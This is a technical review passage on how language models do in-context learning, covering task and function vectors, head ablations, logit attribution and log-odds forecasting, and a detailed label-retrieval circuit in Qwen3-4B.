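In 2023 two research groups showed that a single vector can hold much of what a model learns from its examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They extracted and tested a task vector in three steps:

1. Replace "Corn" with a dummy query such as "Plum", so that the vector can't contain the answer for corn.
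2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" with no examples, and overwrite the stream at the arrow with the saved vector.

Over 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using the vector in place of examples kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples. When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA models examples of one task and the vector of another, accuracy on the vector's task was 77–95%.

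In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar vector from attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the labels in those prompts to make the examples useless, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

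Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The test included only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures are roughly shares of its few-shot accuracy. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

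Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers. This limits the use of direct effects in a forecast, because a head that causes later layers to produce antonyms may add almost nothing to the logit of any particular antonym.

Both studies also measured only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a vector restores the margins.

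### Tasks that one vector doesn't capture

Later work found tasks for which these vectors do badly. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested them on eight tasks in four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They began with an exact formula for what examples do to a head's output:

output = w · (output with the examples masked) + b

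Here w is the share of the head's attention that stays on tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head copies from the examples. Examples therefore add new content to a head's output and scale down the output it would have without them, whereas a fixed vector can only add. Xiong and colleagues instead saved the average w and b for every head and applied both to prompts without examples, which they call a task operator. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B.

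| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change to upper case | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a word | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 | 69 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 | 91 |

The share of few-shot accuracy that a vector restores also depends on the model. On translation, function vectors gave 64% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 71% from eight examples. In Qwen3-4B they gave 0%, although eight examples gave 70%.

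The effects of the scaling and the added content also can't be forecast separately. In Qwen3-4B, replaying both at the fixed template tokens of a translation prompt gave 67% accuracy, while replaying either one alone gave 0%, even after the researchers refitted it. Adding the two separately measured effects would therefore have predicted that the examples have no effect.

A single vector also works poorly for rules that no single example can establish. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024; since retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*) compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B. When the model had to name a country's capital, one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%. When it had to label strings 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise, it needed more than seven examples to pass 80%. Patching a task vector worked for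 capitals but left accuracy on the string task near chance (50%).

Zheng and colleagues then copied the vectors at the examples' answer tokens into a prompt with random answers. On a version of the string task using only the letters a and b, the model scored 78% with real examples, 66% with the copied vectors, and 61% with a task vector averaged over many prompts. Copying more positions improved accuracy. In a task that sorts digits into high and low, however, the averaged task vector did slightly better than the copied vectors, at 62% against 60%.

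The hotel prompt is a categorization task of this kind, and in Gao and Gao's circuit its label tokens also store the information from the examples. So a forecast for a longer prompt has to account for every label token and for how heads divide their attention among them.

### Three heads or ninety

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each measure, which is about 20 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. In seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common, but function-vector heads tended to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads. This overlap in behavior makes a simple ablation misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when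 Yin and Steinhardt kept the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, removing the others had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

Twenty heads is still a lot to measure, and some tasks depend mostly on far fewer. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-instruct on prompts with five examples of adding a hidden number k, such as "12 → 19" and "40 → 47", followed by a new number. The model was right 87% of the time. The researchers gave each of its 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1 and trained the coefficients so that the weighted sum of head outputs, when added to a prompt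 without examples, produced the right answer. A penalty pushed most coefficients to zero, leaving 33 heads. The summed outputs of these heads gave 85% accuracy.

Most of the 33 heads seem to carry the format of the answer rather than the value of k. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with their averages over all values of k, and the remaining three heads still gave 79%. Six dimensions of each head's output were enough for 76%. Four of the six track the last digit of k with waves of period 2, 5 and 10, and the other two track its rough size. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that task information concentrates in a small subspace, but they caution that this doesn't recover the full circuit.

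In the addition study, researchers added the output of three heads to a prompt without examples and recovered 90% of the normal accuracy. When they ablated the same heads in ordinary five-example prompts, accuracy fell only to 43%, about half its normal level. The three heads therefore account for either 90% or about half of the effect, depending on the test. The accuracy that remains after ablation must come from other components, perhaps including some that compensate for the missing heads.

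A list of important heads doesn't carry over well to similar tasks either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the examples is one too high. It identified three "function induction" heads in layers 23 and 26 of Llama-3-8B, whereas the three heads for adding k are in layers 13 and 15 of the instruction-tuned version. In Mistral-7B, the off-by-one task involved seven such heads.

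The label circuit is at the other extreme, with roughly ninety reader heads that have a large effect only when combined. These results suggest that two properties of the task help determine which case applies. The first is how much a single example reveals. "12 → 19" fixes k completely, but "The train was late and filthy -> bar" fits many rules. The second is whether one rule, applied in the same way to every query, can produce the answer. One example is often enough to recognize that a task reverses a sequence, but each output token then depends on a different part of the query, and fixed vectors do badly.

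The search method also matters. When Hu and colleagues chose 33 heads by their individual effects, as Todd's group had done, accuracy was 31% instead of 85%, and with only the ten best heads it was 5%. A researcher using the older method might have concluded that no small group of heads carries the task information. Because the studies differ in model, search method and measure, comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes. A fair test would use one model and one search method on a series of tasks that differ only in how many examples are needed to determine the rule.

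### Several strategies in one network

So far the assumption has been that a model has one way of doing a task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four in small two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on sequences from K different Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and each of these had ten states. A network can predict the next state in four ways:

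- It can use how often each state has appeared so far.
- It can use what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is what an induction head does.
- It can recognize from the frequencies of states which training chain it is seeing, and recall that chain's probabilities.
- It can recognize the chain from pairs of neighboring states instead, which is more reliable.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each strategy. In the last circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs into a task vector, and an MLP layer combines this vector with the current state. When they patched the vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network switched to the first chain's probabilities.

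A longer prompt affects the induction and recognition strategies differently. Suppose the true probability of some next state is 30%. After 40 tokens, the current state has appeared about four times, so an induction estimate from those occurrences has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 4), or 23 percentage points. After 400 tokens, the error is about 7 points. A network that recognizes the chain may already have the right probability after 40 tokens, and then the other 360 would not improve its prediction. A learning curve derived from one circuit would therefore be wrong for a network that uses the other.

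Which strategy a network learns depends on K, the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized them. With more, they abruptly formed induction heads, though over some range of K they later drifted back to memorizing. Near the threshold, networks with the same data and architecture but different random starts either formed induction heads quickly or never did during the experiment. The researchers attribute this to competition between circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold.

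In larger models, some heads also change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in the Pythia models around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. A head whose effect is measured at an early checkpoint may therefore do something else later in training.

For forecasts about a finished model, the more serious problem is that the model can change strategy from one prompt to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between two rules according to a cue. One rule is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Ablations in six trained networks showed that the two rules used different groups of components. Effects measured under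 the copying cue would therefore not help forecast answers under the other cue.

Some ordinary label prompts could have the same effect as such a cue, though nobody designed them to. If the sentence to be labeled repeats an earlier one word for word, an induction head can copy the earlier sentence's label. Otherwise, the model has to match by class. A forecaster who measured the heads on prompts with repeated sentences would probably overestimate what induction heads do on prompts without them.

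### From a number of examples to a strength

Suppose a forecaster has extracted a function vector v from five-example prompts. Injecting it into a prompt without examples changes the residual stream from h to h + αv, where α is the strength. To predict the effect of n examples without running the model on them, the forecaster needs the α that gives the same margin as n real examples, but no general rule gives α from n.

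Researchers choose the strength by trying several values. In the addition task, the output of the best single head gave 21% accuracy at its natural strength and 85% at six times that strength. The factor of six came from a search for the highest accuracy and doesn't correspond to any number of examples. Hendel's method avoids the choice by overwriting the residual stream, but it therefore has no strength to adjust when the number of examples changes.

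It might help if every example contributed its own vector and these simply added up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For each example they masked the others, so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query, and extracted a function vector. They then fitted the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

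v ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

The fit was good, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and injecting the fitted vector restored most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise conjectures that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples. But forecasting for a longer prompt requires its weights c, and Wang and colleagues found that these weights shift when the examples can attend to one another.

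Some of the prompts mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones. In a past-tense task, for instance, "cut → cut" would be ambiguous because it also fits a rule of copying the word. When three of ten examples were clear, those three received 32% of the attention on examples if each example was processed separately, and 61% if the examples could attend to one another. On ordinary tasks the shifts were smaller but grew with prompt length. Processing three examples together often made little difference to where the attention was centered, but processing ten together moved it toward earlier examples in nearly every task, a shift that weights fitted on short prompts would not capture.

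Even if all examples had the same raw attention scores, doubling their number wouldn't double their effect. If a head puts half of its attention on four examples, adding four more with the same scores raises their share to two-thirds, an increase of a third. If the head starts at 90%, the share rises to only about 95%. The multiplier therefore differs between heads, depending on the share each starts with. A later section covers the limit this places on what one head can write.

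The contributions of different examples may not be independent either. In the addition task, the strengths of the signals the main head drew from different examples were mostly negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples offset errors from earlier ones. A forecaster who treated the examples as independent measurements of k would overestimate the noise in the total.

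Task operators also work less well when prompts get long. In Llama-3.1-8B, performance on reversing and removing duplicates first improved and then declined as operators were taken from more examples. Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to w approaching zero, which makes the replay noisy. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight examples prevented the decline, and on removing duplicates with 64 examples it outperformed the real prompt. Averaging therefore helps produce the right answer, but a forecast should match what the model does with the real prompt, including its mistakes.

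A forecaster can still measure the matching strength at several prompt lengths and extrapolate, which amounts to fitting a curve to the model's behavior. The additive law for steering and examples, discussed later, is also a curve fitted to behavior.

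## Converting component effects into output probabilities

Suppose a forecaster has predicted the vector that each component will write at the last arrow of an eight-example prompt. Computing the probability of "bar" from these vectors takes several more calculations, and only the first is linear.

| Step | Calculation | Do components' contributions add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Dot product of each vector with the label vectors | Yes |
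| Normalization | Division by the size of the whole stream | Only if the size stays fixed |
| Softmax | Comparison with every other token's logit | Not in probabilities |
| Sampling | A random draw for each token of the answer | No |

### From a vector to a margin

The first two steps give the margin between the labels:

margin = (w · x) / S, where S = √(average of the squared entries of x)

Here x is the final residual stream at the arrow, and w is the vector for "bar" minus the vector for "foo", with each entry multiplied by a learned constant. The numerator is a sum of one term per component, and a component's direct effect is its term divided by S.

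S depends on the whole stream, so a head's effect can change even if its output doesn't. If a head's term is 5 and S is 10, the head adds 0.5 nats. A longer prompt might add material to the stream that favors neither label but raises S to 12.5. The same head output then adds only 0.4 nats.

Because of the division, the margin depends on the direction of x but not on its length. For a small change Δ in the stream,

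change in margin ≈ (w · Δ) / S − margin × (x · Δ) / (x · x)

The second term corrects for the change in the stream's length. If a component's output is exactly a tenth of x and the prompt has a margin of 2 nats, the component's direct effect is 0.2 nats. But removing the component shortens the stream without changing its direction, so the margin stays at 2 nats. This is also one cause of the self-repair described earlier.

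The correction can be large. In the video model studied in *READ* (2026), 32–44% of the readout direction (the counterpart of w) was parallel to the stream and so had no effect on the logit. The formula above also holds only for small changes, but a typical block in that model moved the stream by 24% of its length. *READ* therefore averages the slope over the whole path of each block's update to the stream.

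### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

The split into direct effects is called direct logit attribution. Researchers usually take S from a run of the model and treat it as a constant, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does for models trained on a controlled in-context learning task. With S fixed, the terms can be added together, and in a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) their sum came within 0.04 nats of the exact margin of 4.31.

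In the same example, the final layer added only 0.7 nats in total. Its features for verifying and checking added 3.5, but other features offset most of that. If a new prompt changed the 3.5 by a fifth and left the rest alone, the layer's contribution would double or fall to zero, depending on the direction of the change.

Direct logit attribution leaves out a component's influence on later components, so it credits whichever component wrote to the logit last. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, Gao and Gao credit most of the answer to heads in the last six layers, although those heads pass on information that earlier heads collected. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested the method for finding circuits in a transformer that searches for formulas to fit data, and found that it selected many more components than patching showed to be necessary and provided no principled cutoff.

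*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which shows a prediction forming across the layers. The lens applies the final normalization, label vectors and softmax to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting guesses were often close to the final answer long before the last layer. But when a sentence about the word "plasma" was repeated, the lens showed the correct copy only in the last few layers, although the model must have been carrying the information in some other form before then.

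The lens can miss such information because a model need not store its intermediate predictions in the final layer's format. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same answer, but the lens output would be nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models and proposed training a small translator for each layer.

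Neither the lens nor direct logit attribution divides a probability among components. The lens gives a probability at each layer, and the contributions from direct logit attribution add up only in logits. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits the probability exactly by layer. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, for example, 0.59 of the probability of the token "anoi" came from layer 16. By default, each layer's share is the lens's probability at that layer minus its probability at the previous chosen layer. The shares must therefore add up, but they depend on which layers the researcher chooses and leave out each layer's effects through later layers.

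Any split of a change in probability among components has a similar problem. Suppose two heads each add 2 nats to the log-odds of an answer, which start at −4. The first head raises the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.12, and the second raises it to 0.50. The heads have equal effects on the log-odds, but whichever one we count second gets credit for almost four times as much of the increase in probability.

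### What one nat is worth

When a model chooses between two answers, the effect of one extra nat on the probability depends on where the probability starts:

| Starting probability | After adding one nat | Gain in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.6 |

We can't convert a component's effect in nats into a change in probability without knowing the starting probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, addresses this by grouping prompts according to how likely the word was to begin with.

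Overestimating the log-odds of a failure by half a nat multiplies the predicted odds by 1.65. If the true probability is 1%, the forecast will be 1.6%. Over a million uses, that small difference means predicting about 16,400 failures instead of 10,000.

With more than two possible tokens, even an exact margin and starting point are not enough. Suppose "bar" and "foo" each start with a probability of 0.30 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.40. Three components could each raise the margin by one nat with different results:

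| What the component does | New probability of "bar" |
|---|---:|
| Lowers the logit of "foo" by 1 | 0.37 |
| Raises the logit of "bar" by 1 | 0.54 |
| Raises "bar" by 2 and "foo" by 1 | 0.65 |

This explains how an extra mention of John could raise the right name's probability by ten points in GPT-2 small while hardly changing the margin. Most of the gain must have come from tokens other than the two names. These other tokens matter most when the prompt has few examples. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B answered with a label on only 10% of prompts in which no label had appeared twice. On such prompts, a perfect forecast of the margin would compare two tokens that the model rarely produces.

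### Why forecasters work in log-odds

Effects that don't add up in probabilities often come close to adding up in log-odds, partly because the residual stream is a sum and the step from it to logits is nearly linear if S changes little. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two quite different interventions. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a persona answering "Yes" or "No" to questions, and they added a steering vector for that persona.

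A formula that adds the effects of steering and in-context examples in log-odds predicted the probability of the persona's answer at new steering strengths, with an average correlation of 0.98. Under this formula, a given steering vector adds the same number of nats to the log-odds whether the prompt has few examples or many. Its effect on the probability is large when that probability is near 0.5 and very small once the examples have made the answer nearly certain.

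This is good evidence for making forecasts in log-odds, but the relationship did not hold under strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also fitted averages over many prompts better than it fitted the raw data.

### Averaging over prompts

Converting an average margin into a probability doesn't give the average probability. If the log-odds of "bar" are −6 on one prompt and 0 on another, the probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.50, with a mean of about 0.25. The mean log-odds are −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05.

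Mean log-odds can rise while mean probability falls. If a change to two prompts moves the log-odds from −6 to −3 on the first and from 0 to −1 on the second, the mean log-odds rise by one nat. But the mean probability falls from 0.25 to 0.16, because the first prompt's log-odds are so low that even a large gain barely changes its probability. To avoid this error, a forecaster can add up the effects in log-odds for each prompt, convert each total into a probability, and then average the probabilities.

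Scores based on logit differences have a related weakness. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that these differences have no upper limit, so a circuit that greatly overshoots the model's margin at one size can make up for falling short at another.

### From one token to a whole answer

All of this concerns a single token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the earlier tokens, so errors in the log-probabilities add up along the answer. A forecast that is 0.1 nats too high on every token is 2 nats too high after 20 tokens, which overstates the answer's probability by a factor of about 7.4. If the errors were random and independent, the typical total would be only 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45 nats, a factor of about 1.6. A steady bias is therefore much worse than random error of the same size,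 and several of the problems described earlier, such as a fixed error term in a replacement model, produce steady biases.

Most circuit studies avoid the problem by scoring only the first token of the answer. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) notes that if the answer is "2 * 5", the usual score checks only the "2". When the study scored its Qwen3-8B circuits on complete answers, the results for two spelling tasks were broadly similar, but one arithmetic circuit became less faithful. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends the search for circuits to answers of several tokens.

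The sampling temperature also changes the probabilities, because the sampler divides every logit by it before the softmax. A margin of 1 nat gives the higher-scoring of two answers a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Halving the temperature also doubles any error in the margin. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top token, so an error matters only if it changes which token that is.

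People usually want to forecast a behavior rather than an exact wording. A model can refuse a request in thousands of ways, so the probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every response a judge would call a refusal. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and each sentence of that reasoning can change the outcome.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open reasoning models, in six tests of behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some responses that showed the behavior and some that did not. In one case, the model complied in seven of ten continuations when its reasoning opened with "Okay" and in four of ten when it opened with "Alright",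 a difference that could be due to chance.

### Attempts to predict whole responses

Kortukov and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final behavior from the model's activations at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64–91% of the time. Their probabilities were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for refusal, sycophancy and obedience to injected instructions, and by 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice tests. Part of this error comes from noise in the target, since estimating a true probability of 50% from ten continuations gives an average error of 0.12. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse, so a feature that activates when the text contains a refusal may be of little use for predicting one.

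*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes networks trained on 500,000 prompts to predict, before Qwen3.5-9B starts answering, its average activation over the whole answer. Probes applied to one network's predictions ranked answers by unwanted behavior better than probes using only the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. Ranking doesn't test whether a predicted probability is right, and the networks that also predicted how much answers vary overstated the variance by 30% to 96%. The forecasts are also specific to one set of sampling rules.

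These methods predict behavior without explaining which components produce it. Attribution methods have begun to cover whole responses too. Arora and colleagues sampled complete responses, had another model score them, and used the scores to rank the weight changes from fine-tuning by their importance to a behavior. About 1–2% of the weights were enough to reverse the behavior, but the method doesn't estimate how much each weight contributes to it.

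Attribution graphs are harder to extend, because each one explains a single token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead builds graphs from features of activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. When a chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, these features indicated that the answer was wrong, while single-token features did not. But averaging discards the detail needed to calculate any one token's logit. When applied to single tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder had a larger error than predicting zero would have.

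Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, come closest to predicting what an internal change does to a judged response. Their calculation resembles a direct effect:

predicted side effect = r · (W v)

Here v is the steering vector for one behavior, W is a linear map that estimates what v becomes four or five layers later, and r is a probe for another behavior. The researchers learned W and r from unsteered responses. To test the predictions, they generated about 128,000 steered responses from each of three models and had a judge model score every response on 67 behaviors.

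For the strongest tenth of predicted side effects, the method predicted the right direction 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The target is uncertain, since human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 behaviors tested. The method also doesn't give calibrated effect sizes. Ranking behaviors by their average change under other steering vectors, without using v, identified the largest side effects more accurately.

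## One complete attempt: forecasting label retrieval from a measured circuit

Most circuit studies stop once they have shown which components matter. Gao and Gao also fitted an equation to the step in their label prompts where heads look up the matching labels, then used it to predict how the same heads would behave on prompts with fewer or more examples per label. They wrote down other predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) had already outlined a three-step circuit in which label tokens store task information that a later head reads.

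### The parts of the circuit

On this account, the model uses the prompt as a small lookup table. Each label token is a slot that holds the label and the class of the sentence before it, and a slot matches the new sentence if it holds the same class. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the parts are:

| Part | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Middle layers | Copy each sentence's class into the slot after it |
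| Repeat detectors | 16 heads, layers 1–9 | Mark labels that have appeared before |
| Pooling heads | Layers 20–23 | Carry those marks to the last arrow, where they open a "gate" |
| Query heads | 2 heads, layers 22–23 | Work out the class of the new sentence |
| Readers | About 90 heads, mostly layers 21–29 | Attend to matching slots and copy their labels |
| Brakes | 24 heads, layers 22–34 | Lower the logit of the most recent label |
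| Copiers | Layers 30–35 | Turn what the readers collected into logits |

SmolLM3 and Llama have the same kinds of parts as Qwen, but in different numbers and layers. For example, neither has a pair of query heads as important as Qwen's.

Gao and Gao found the parts by patching between twin prompts that differ in one respect. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt moved Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats. Patching only the value vectors of eight readers from the twin moved it by 2.16 nats in the same direction, while patching their keys moved it by 0.56 nats the other way. Replacing a sentence with one of the opposite class moved the margin by 2.87 nats. The readers' keys accounted for 0.55 nats of that change and their values for none. The slot therefore holds the label in its values and the class in its keys.

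Patching the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer reproduced the full 7.18 nats, but this result was uninformative. A reviewer pointed out that the patch must reproduce the full effect in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only in their label tokens.

They also wrote the class into the slots by hand, in SmolLM3, on prompts where the model failed to make the connection itself. Adding the class direction at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats. If the effect were proportional, doubling the dose would have raised it by 0.74, but the measured gain fell to 0.20. The same two doses spread over four layers gave gains of 0.56 and 0.69. Some classes never reach the slots. For instance, the models did not learn to label words by their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained.

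### The gate

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head can't stop attending. Many models have an attention sink, a position near the start of the text that receives attention not needed elsewhere. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that 60% of Mistral-7B's attention went to sinks on passages from novels. At the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off.

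In Gao and Gao's prompts, the sink is the first position. When no label has repeated, one of Qwen's sharpest readers puts 91% of its attention there and copies almost nothing. A single direction in the residual stream at the last arrow strongly affects how much attention goes to the sink. The projection onto this direction is about +18 for prompts with a repeated label and about −21 for their counterparts without repeats. Adding the direction to a prompt without repeats lowered the sink's attention score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers.

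The gate explains why accuracy jumps sharply between one example per label and two. It also means a forecaster can't look at each label separately, because the model can retrieve a label that appears only once as long as the other labels in the prompt repeat.

The gate's strength has to be measured in each model. When no label had repeated, Llama answered with a label on 67% of prompts and Qwen on 10%. Removing Qwen's repeat detectors closed only half the distance between +18 and −21, and Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half. In the other two models, removing the detectors moved the gate signal in the predicted direction, but the margin did not move with it.

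They also trained small transformers on a synthetic version of the task. A gate appeared only when the training data included cases where copying a label from a prompt without repeats was a mistake, so a model's architecture isn't enough to tell whether it has a gate.

### Many small contributions

The direct effects sum to within about 0.05 nats of the model's own margin, so they show which components contribute to it. On one set of twelve-example prompts, Qwen's margin of 0.68 nats included 0.66 from attention in the copiers' layers, 0.14 from attention in the readers' layers, and −0.11 from the late MLP layers.

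No head in Qwen writes more than 0.2 nats directly. There is a limit on what any head can write:

direct effect ≤ m · ‖W_OV Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / S

Here m is the share of the head's attention on the slots, Δv is the difference between what the head reads from slots with one label and from slots with the other, w is the readout direction for the margin, and S is the size of the final stream. If every head contributes less than 0.2 nats, a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. In practice, when the new sentence changes class, 14 heads account for half of the direct change and 46 account for 80%.

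Gao and Gao use this limit to explain why there are so many readers. It explains the copiers better than the readers, because it restricts only what a head writes directly to the logits. The two query heads together move the margin by 0.53 nats by influencing later heads, and most of the readers' effect is also indirect. In Qwen, later attention heads carry a quarter to a third of the readers' effect, the late MLP layers carry about 40%, and the remaining third goes directly to the logits.

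The readers do depend on one another, though. Removing twenty of them together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09 and removing twenty random heads barely changed it. Amplifying a few readers did not make up for losing the rest, as it should have if there were many readers only because each one is weak. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts whose labels were rare words such as "zorp", and multiplying their output by eight broke the model. Removing the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and it was still 0.46 nats below its original value after the three were amplified fourfold. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen carry information that these three lack.

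Single-head measurements also estimated joint effects poorly. For heads outside the named set in layers 22 and 23, the effects of removing each head alone on the rare-word prompts added up to a 0.01-nat fall in the margin. Removing them together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats. Some heads that had lowered the margin while the others were present stopped doing so once the others were removed.

### Whether the named heads are enough

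Gao and Gao tested the whole circuit by keeping the named heads and the late MLP layers and replacing the output of every other head at the last arrow. The intact model still built the slots, so the test covers only how the model reads them.

The result depended on the replacement value. Replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over ordinary text lowered the margin on rare-word prompts from 1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping random heads instead gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish keeping the circuit from keeping no heads. These averages were far from the heads' normal outputs on label prompts. Miller and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the replacement value in the IOI circuit, which scored lower with outputs from other prompts than with averages. For a similar reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main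 experiments with averages in place of zeros.

A closer match helped, but it was easy to get wrong. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took replacement outputs from the next prompt in their dataset, which happened to contain the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The circuit of 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on prompts with labels such as "foo" and "bar". After they matched the label pair and changed the sentences, it fell 0.28 nats short. These are the corrected margins in nats:

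| Heads kept at the last arrow | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The set of 189 includes heads that they found later, using prompts with ordinary words as labels. They call this circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because it retrieves the label at least as well as the full model, while a random set of the same size does not. However, it estimates the model's margin less accurately than keeping no heads does. It overshoots by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, while the empty set falls short by 0.69 and 0.95. The circuit has the right mechanism but overestimates the margin because the heads left out of it mostly reduce the margin.

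### A formula for attention

The equation describes how much attention a reader pays to the slots that match the new sentence. Adding the same number to every score in a softmax changes nothing, so we can set the score of the non-matching slots to zero, which gives each of them a mass (e raised to its score) of 1. Suppose that the prompt has N slots, that n of them match, and that every matching slot has the same score L. The matching slots then have a total mass of n·e^L and the others N − n. If c is the mass of everything else, meaning the sink and all the ordinary words,

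attention to matching slots = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

For example, if L = 2 (so e^L = 7.39) and c = 30, the head should put 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 30) = 0.55 of its attention on the matching slots when six of twelve slots match. When nine of eighteen match, it should put 66.5 / (66.5 + 9 + 30) = 0.63 of its attention on them.

The gate changes c. If the sink accounted for all 30 and closing the gate raised its score by 3.25 nats, the sink's mass would grow to about 774 and the first figure would drop from 0.55 to 0.05.

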